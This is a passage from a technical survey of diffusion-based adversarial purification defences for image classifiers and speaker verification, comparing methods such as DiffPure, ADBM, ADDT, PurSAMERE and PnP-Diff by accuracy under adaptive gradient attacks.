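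*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss of accuracy "purification error" and illustrates it with data that peak at 1 and −1. Heavy noise can move a point that starts near 1 so far that denoising takes it to −1. The equivalent for photographs would be a clean, convincing picture of the wrong kind of object.

### What clean training saves and costs

DiffPure needs no adversarial images, class labels or access to the target model, so it avoids the gradient evaluations used to build the guided denoiser's training set. The same purifier can protect any classifier that works on similar images.

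Most of the computation happens when the system is running, because every purification step runs a large network. On one H100 graphics processor, Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds per ImageNet picture for DiffPure with 100 steps. A later version by Lee and Kim, which purifies each picture eight times, took 46.98 seconds. The guided denoisers' competition entry had taken about half a second.

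### Lower scores under stronger attacks

DiffPure's many steps and its randomness also make it hard to test. An exact gradient has to pass back through every step, which takes a great deal of memory. The noise differs on every run, so a gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. Attackers deal with this by averaging over K runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT):

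g = (1/K) · Σ_k ∇J(T(P(x*, ω_k)), y)

Here P is the purifier, T is the classifier, and ω_k stands for all the random values drawn in run k.

Li and colleagues compared their attack with evaluations by Nie and colleagues (2022), Chen and colleagues (2023), and Lee and Kim (2023). All the results are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. DiffPure is about 90% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack on DiffPure and classifier | Accuracy under attack |
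|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | 71.29% |
| Chen and colleagues | 53.52% |
| Lee and Kim | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues: 200 steps of PGD, averaging 20 runs | 45.83% |

Li and colleagues computed the full gradient by storing only some of the intermediate results and recalculating the rest. Doubling the number of runs or steps did not make the attack more successful. The attack already needs 4,000 complete purifications per image, or 400,000 network evaluations not counting the backward passes, so they tested only 512 images, three times.

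The highest score in the table comes from BPDA, which treats the purifier's gradient as 1. Wang and colleagues explain that this works badly because a diffusion purifier substantially changes even clean pictures, so an attacker who assumes that it returns its input unchanged gets the wrong gradient. In their substitute attacks on DiffPure, with ImageNet pictures at ε = 4, BPDA succeeded 15.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for PGD with the substitute's real gradient.

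Even at 45.83%, DiffPure is far more robust than the guided denoiser, which scored 9.7% under PGD on the full CIFAR-10 system. It is about level with the adversarially trained classifier that Uesato and colleagues measured at 47%, but well below the best such classifiers, which now exceed 73% under AutoAttack at the same budget. Training without attacked images therefore did not make DiffPure less robust than a denoiser trained on oblivious attacks.

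### Removing the perturbation or hiding from the attacker

The fall in DiffPure's scores makes it unclear how much of its robustness comes from removing perturbations and how much from the difficulty of computing a good attack. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. With 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, DiffPure scored 69.04% when the attacker used one run per step and 55.96% when it averaged ten runs per step.

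They then gave the attacker the random values, which made the purifier deterministic to the attacker. They tested two samplers, the procedures that remove noise from the noisy picture. DDPM adds fresh noise at every denoising step, while DDIM adds noise only at the start.

When the attacker knew only the starting noise, the DDPM purifier kept a significant part of its robustness, but the DDIM purifier lost almost all of it. When the attacker also knew the later noise, the DDPM purifier lost most of its robustness too. If the starting noise had erased the perturbation, both purifiers should have stayed robust in the first test. Liu and colleagues concluded that these purifiers mainly use randomness to keep attackers away from the most damaging direction, and that their ability to remove a perturbation can be weak.

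Liu and Wei found that a diffusion purifier pulls similar pictures together even with its randomness fixed, but this doesn't rule out a successful attack. They measured an average over randomly scattered pictures, and an attacker needs only one direction in which the differences survive.

How much the deterministic test matters depends on the deployment. A server that draws new random values for each image and keeps them secret faces only the averaged attack. The deterministic attack becomes realistic if the attacker can learn the random number generator's seed. The deterministic test is also the better measure of what the network itself removes.

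The sampler affects speed as well as robustness. Li and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps and repeated their averaged attack at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10.

| Sampler and pictures | 100 steps | 10 steps | 5 steps | 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, clean | 90.49% | 84.77% | 68.75% | 17.58% |
| DDPM, attacked | 45.83% | 41.02% | 31.25% | Not reported |
| DDIM, clean | 93.50% | 92.18% | 92.38% | 91.80% |
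| DDIM, attacked | 41.21% | 41.02% | 42.16% | 41.41% |

With DDIM, a single step did almost as well as 100. Replacing 100-step DDPM with one-step DDIM therefore cuts network evaluations by 99% and lowers robustness by about four points.

### A bridge from attacked pictures to clean ones

If the weakness is that a diffusion model has never trained on adversarial perturbations, a natural response is to put them back into its training. Li and colleagues did this with the Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model (ADBM). During training, a separate module generates an adversarial perturbation a for a clean picture x, and the noisy training picture becomes

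x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z + c_t · a

The weight c_t controls how much of the perturbation is present at step t:

c_t = ᾱ_T · (1 − ᾱ_t) / (√ᾱ_t · (1 − ᾱ_T))

Purification starts at step T, where c_t equals √ᾱ_T, so the picture contains the whole perturbation, scaled down by the same factor as the picture itself. At step 0, c_t is zero. On the usual schedule with T = 100, about a quarter of the perturbation is left at step 50. Li and colleagues derived this formula so that the purifier can be used without knowing a, since a defender receives only the sum of the picture and the perturbation.

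The network's target changes to match:

target = z + (c_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t)) · a

This is the whole difference between the noisy picture and the faded clean one, including both the random noise and the adversarial perturbation. Without the perturbation, the formula reduces to ordinary diffusion training, so the method can fine-tune an existing model instead of training a new one. In effect, ADBM trains the diffusion model to do what Liao and colleagues' pixel-guided denoiser does, but on images with heavy noise added.

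Li and colleagues report that ADBM was on average 4.4 percentage points more accurate than DiffPure under their adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, and about as accurate on clean images. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) reprints the individual results. When attacks could change each pixel by at most ε = 8, DiffPure scored 42.2% and ADBM 47.7%.

DiffPure's 42.2% is almost the same as its score with five DDIM steps. ADBM scores only about two points higher than DiffPure with 100 DDPM steps, which reaches 45.83%. Much of ADBM's benefit may therefore be that a fast purifier can match or slightly exceed a slow one.

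### Training against a single denoising step

Liu and colleagues also brought adversarial examples back into training, with a method called adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT). Running a full attack through 100 denoising steps for every training batch would take far too much computation, so they attacked a shorter version of the process.

1. The program adds Gaussian noise and the current adversarial perturbation to a labelled training picture.
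2. The diffusion model predicts the clean picture in one step, x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z_θ) / √ᾱ_t.
3. A ready-trained classifier labels the prediction. The program adjusts the perturbation to increase the classifier's error, leaving the weights of both networks fixed.
4. It reshapes the perturbation to look more like Gaussian noise. It does this by rank, replacing the largest value with the largest from a Gaussian sample, the second largest with the second largest, and so on.
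5. It updates the diffusion model on pictures containing this perturbation, then returns to step 1.

Diffusion models assume Gaussian noise, so the method reshapes the perturbation that the attack found and trains the model on the modified version. Like joint adversarial training, it needs labels, a classifier and new attacks throughout training, so it brings back most of the requirements that training on clean images had removed.

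For CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of ε = 8, Hoang and colleagues list Liu and colleagues' results for the deterministic attack beside those of their own purifier, PurSAMERE.

| Purifier | Clean | Deterministic attack |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 85.94% | 16.8% |
| DDPM with ADDT | 85.64% | 17.09% |
| DDIM | 88.38% | 4.98% |
| DDIM with ADDT | 88.77% | 39.16% |
| PurSAMERE, search radius 2 | 91.18% | 48.17% |
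| PurSAMERE, search radius 3 | 85.68% | 69.08% |

ADDT raised the DDIM purifier's accuracy by 34 points and the DDPM purifier's by only 0.3. Hoang and colleagues do not comment on the difference. It most likely arises because ADDT attacks a single denoising step, which closely resembles DDIM but not DDPM. In Li and colleagues' tests, one step of DDIM gave nearly the same accuracy as 100 steps, while one step of DDPM gave only 17.58% accuracy on clean images.

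DDPM's result depends on a long series of steps, with new noise at each one. An attacker who knows all the noise can build a perturbation that exploits the whole series, and single-step training includes no examples of such perturbations.

The very uneven gains could also be the result of a copying error. If someone swapped the two ADDT results, the correct gains would be 22 points for DDPM and 12 for DDIM, which would be less surprising. The experiment needs to be repeated independently before anyone builds on the uneven gains.

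### A deterministic purifier

PurSAMERE avoids the problem of known randomness by having none to hide. It uses a network trained on clean pictures with Gaussian noise, but instead of adding noise and removing it, it searches near the incoming picture for one that the network reconstructs well. The quantity it minimises is

R(x, σ) = average over z of ‖x − x̂(x + σz)‖² / σ²

where x̂(x + σz) is the network's estimate of the clean picture after noise of size σ has been added to x. Hoang and colleagues show that, for small σ, lowering R tends to move a picture towards a peak in the distribution of clean pictures, where classifiers should be more reliable.

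The search goes through 232 noise levels, from large to small. At each level it first takes a short step that increases R and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the point before that step and uses the gradient to lower R. This steers the search away from narrow dips, which may only be errors in the network. A fixed radius limits how far the result can move from the input, and a fixed seed makes the noise the same every time. Each level needs two gradients, each using four noisy copies, so one picture needs 1,856 gradient evaluations.

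Hoang and colleagues measured the 69.08% in the table with BPDA, a weaker attack than those used on the other purifiers. The result would be impressive under an equally strong attack, but DiffPure's accuracy was 81.40% under BPDA and 45.83% under a stronger attack. The table in *PurSAMERE* also lists Liu and colleagues' results under BPDA, although they describe their deterministic attack as PGD with known random values. Hoang and colleagues also compare PurSAMERE's results under BPDA with ADBM's results under full-gradient attacks.

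Accuracy on 1,000 pictures was still 67.9% when BPDA was extended to 200 steps. This suggests that the attack had little more to gain from its approximate gradient, but it doesn't show that an attack with the exact gradient would fail. Computing the exact gradient would take a lot of computation, because the purifier's search itself uses gradients and an attacker would need second derivatives. An attack that only queries the system would avoid this difficulty, and a deterministic purifier is an easier target for such attacks than a random one.

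PurSAMERE's classifier was also trained on purified copies of the clean training images. The method needs no adversarial examples, but a defender cannot expect the same results from placing it in front of an existing classifier.

### Evidence from speaker verification

Diffusion purification adds noise to an input and then removes it. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step contributes when the input is speech. A speaker verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. Its equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people at the same rate, so lower is better.

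AudioPure, a diffusion purifier trained on genuine speech, processed recordings before they reached a speaker verification network called ECAPA-TDNN. The recordings came from VoxCeleb1, a collection of speech from online videos. The attack used 50 steps of momentum iterative FGSM and changed no audio value by more than 30. Without a defence, it raised the equal error rate from 1.25% to 69.35%.

With one step of noise and denoising, AudioPure reduced the error on attacked speech to 3.85%. Adding the noise without denoising reduced it to 4.05%, in less than a tenth of the time. When Bai and colleagues scaled the signal in the same way but added no noise, the error stayed at 69.35%. They concluded that most of the robustness comes from adding noise.

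That conclusion holds for an oblivious attacker, but their own adaptive test is evidence against it as a general rule. The last column below shows the error when the attacker computed gradients through the defence and the verifier together.

| Defence | Genuine speech | Attack on the verifier alone | Attack on defence and verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Gaussian noise only | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
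| PnP-Diff | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Plain Gaussian noise matched AudioPure against the oblivious attack but failed against the adaptive one, where its error was four times as high as AudioPure's. Denoising, which seemed unnecessary under the oblivious attack, lowered the error by 31 points under the adaptive one. The description of the adaptive attack does not mention averaging over runs, so all four defences might do worse under a stronger test.

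Bai and colleagues' own method, PnP-Diff, uses adversarial examples in another way. A network predicts helpful noise for each recording, and the method mixes this with Gaussian noise and adds the result to the speech. They trained it on PGD examples made against ECAPA-TDNN. Compared with AudioPure, the one-step version did less damage to genuine speech and ran more than three times as fast, but the adaptive attack was slightly more successful against it. The two-step version was only about one point better than AudioPure under that attack. Training on adversarial examples mainly improved speed and accuracy on genuine speech.

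Training on adversarial examples did not make up for leaving out the noise either. DAP, a diffusion purifier trained on the same adversarial data as PnP-Diff, denoises the attacked speech without adding noise first. Its error was 28.15% under the oblivious attack, about seven times AudioPure's. The two purifiers differ in other ways, so the result does not show that adversarial training data did any harm.

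### Purifiers for photographs in 2026

Nguyen and colleagues' NADD is still trained only on clean images, but it adds more noise than earlier purifiers, both at the start and during denoising. To limit the loss of detail, it corrects the image as it denoises so that the result falls within a ring around the original. The ring's outer edge keeps the image recognisable, and its inner edge keeps it from returning to the adversarial images close to the original.

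NADD scored 44.23% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at ε = 4, which Nguyen and colleagues call a record for both purification and adversarial training. It can't be a record for adversarial training in general, because Reznik and colleagues list 62.3% for the adversarially trained Swin-L under the same attack and budget. NADD takes 1.08 seconds per image. The advertised 47-fold speedup is over Lee and Kim's eight-run version, and NADD is only about four times as fast as DiffPure.

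*AMRM-Pure* uses a network that hides patches of a picture and rebuilds them from the rest. Adversarial perturbations, even those too small to see, change which of the remaining patches the network relies on, and the purifier adjusts the picture to reduce that change. The basic method does not use a classification loss, but the paper reports that fine-tuning with one improved accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures.

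### Does the choice of training attack matter again?

A purifier trained on adversarial examples could overfit to them, as the guided denoiser did. Diffusion purifiers have some protection against this because their networks have already learned to restore images from random noise, and the purifiers still add that noise to every input, whatever the attack.

The results for ADBM fit this explanation. Li and colleagues used limits on the change to each pixel, on the total length of the perturbation, and on the sum of its absolute changes. In the figures reprinted by Hoang and colleagues, ADBM improved on DiffPure by 5.5 points with the first limit and by 2.5 points with the second, from 60.8% to 63.3%. The figure for ADBM with the third limit is a misprint, because it does not agree with the average beside it, which implies about 49.5%, against 44.3% for DiffPure. Li and colleagues also report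 that ADBM was competitive with adversarial training on attacks seen in training and much better on unseen ones.

PnP-Diff was trained on PGD with a limit on the perturbation's overall size, but its error also stayed below 5% against two attacks that limit the change to each audio sample. It also protected three verifiers whose adversarial examples it had not trained on. All of these attacks follow the gradient and spread small changes over the whole recording, so they resemble PnP-Diff's training attack more than JSMA or the spatial attack resembled the guided denoiser's.

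If the figures are right, ADDT's large gain with one sampler and negligible gain with the other would mean that its benefit depends on how closely the training attack imitates the purifier in use. A defender who changed the sampler to save time or add randomness might then have to retrain the model.
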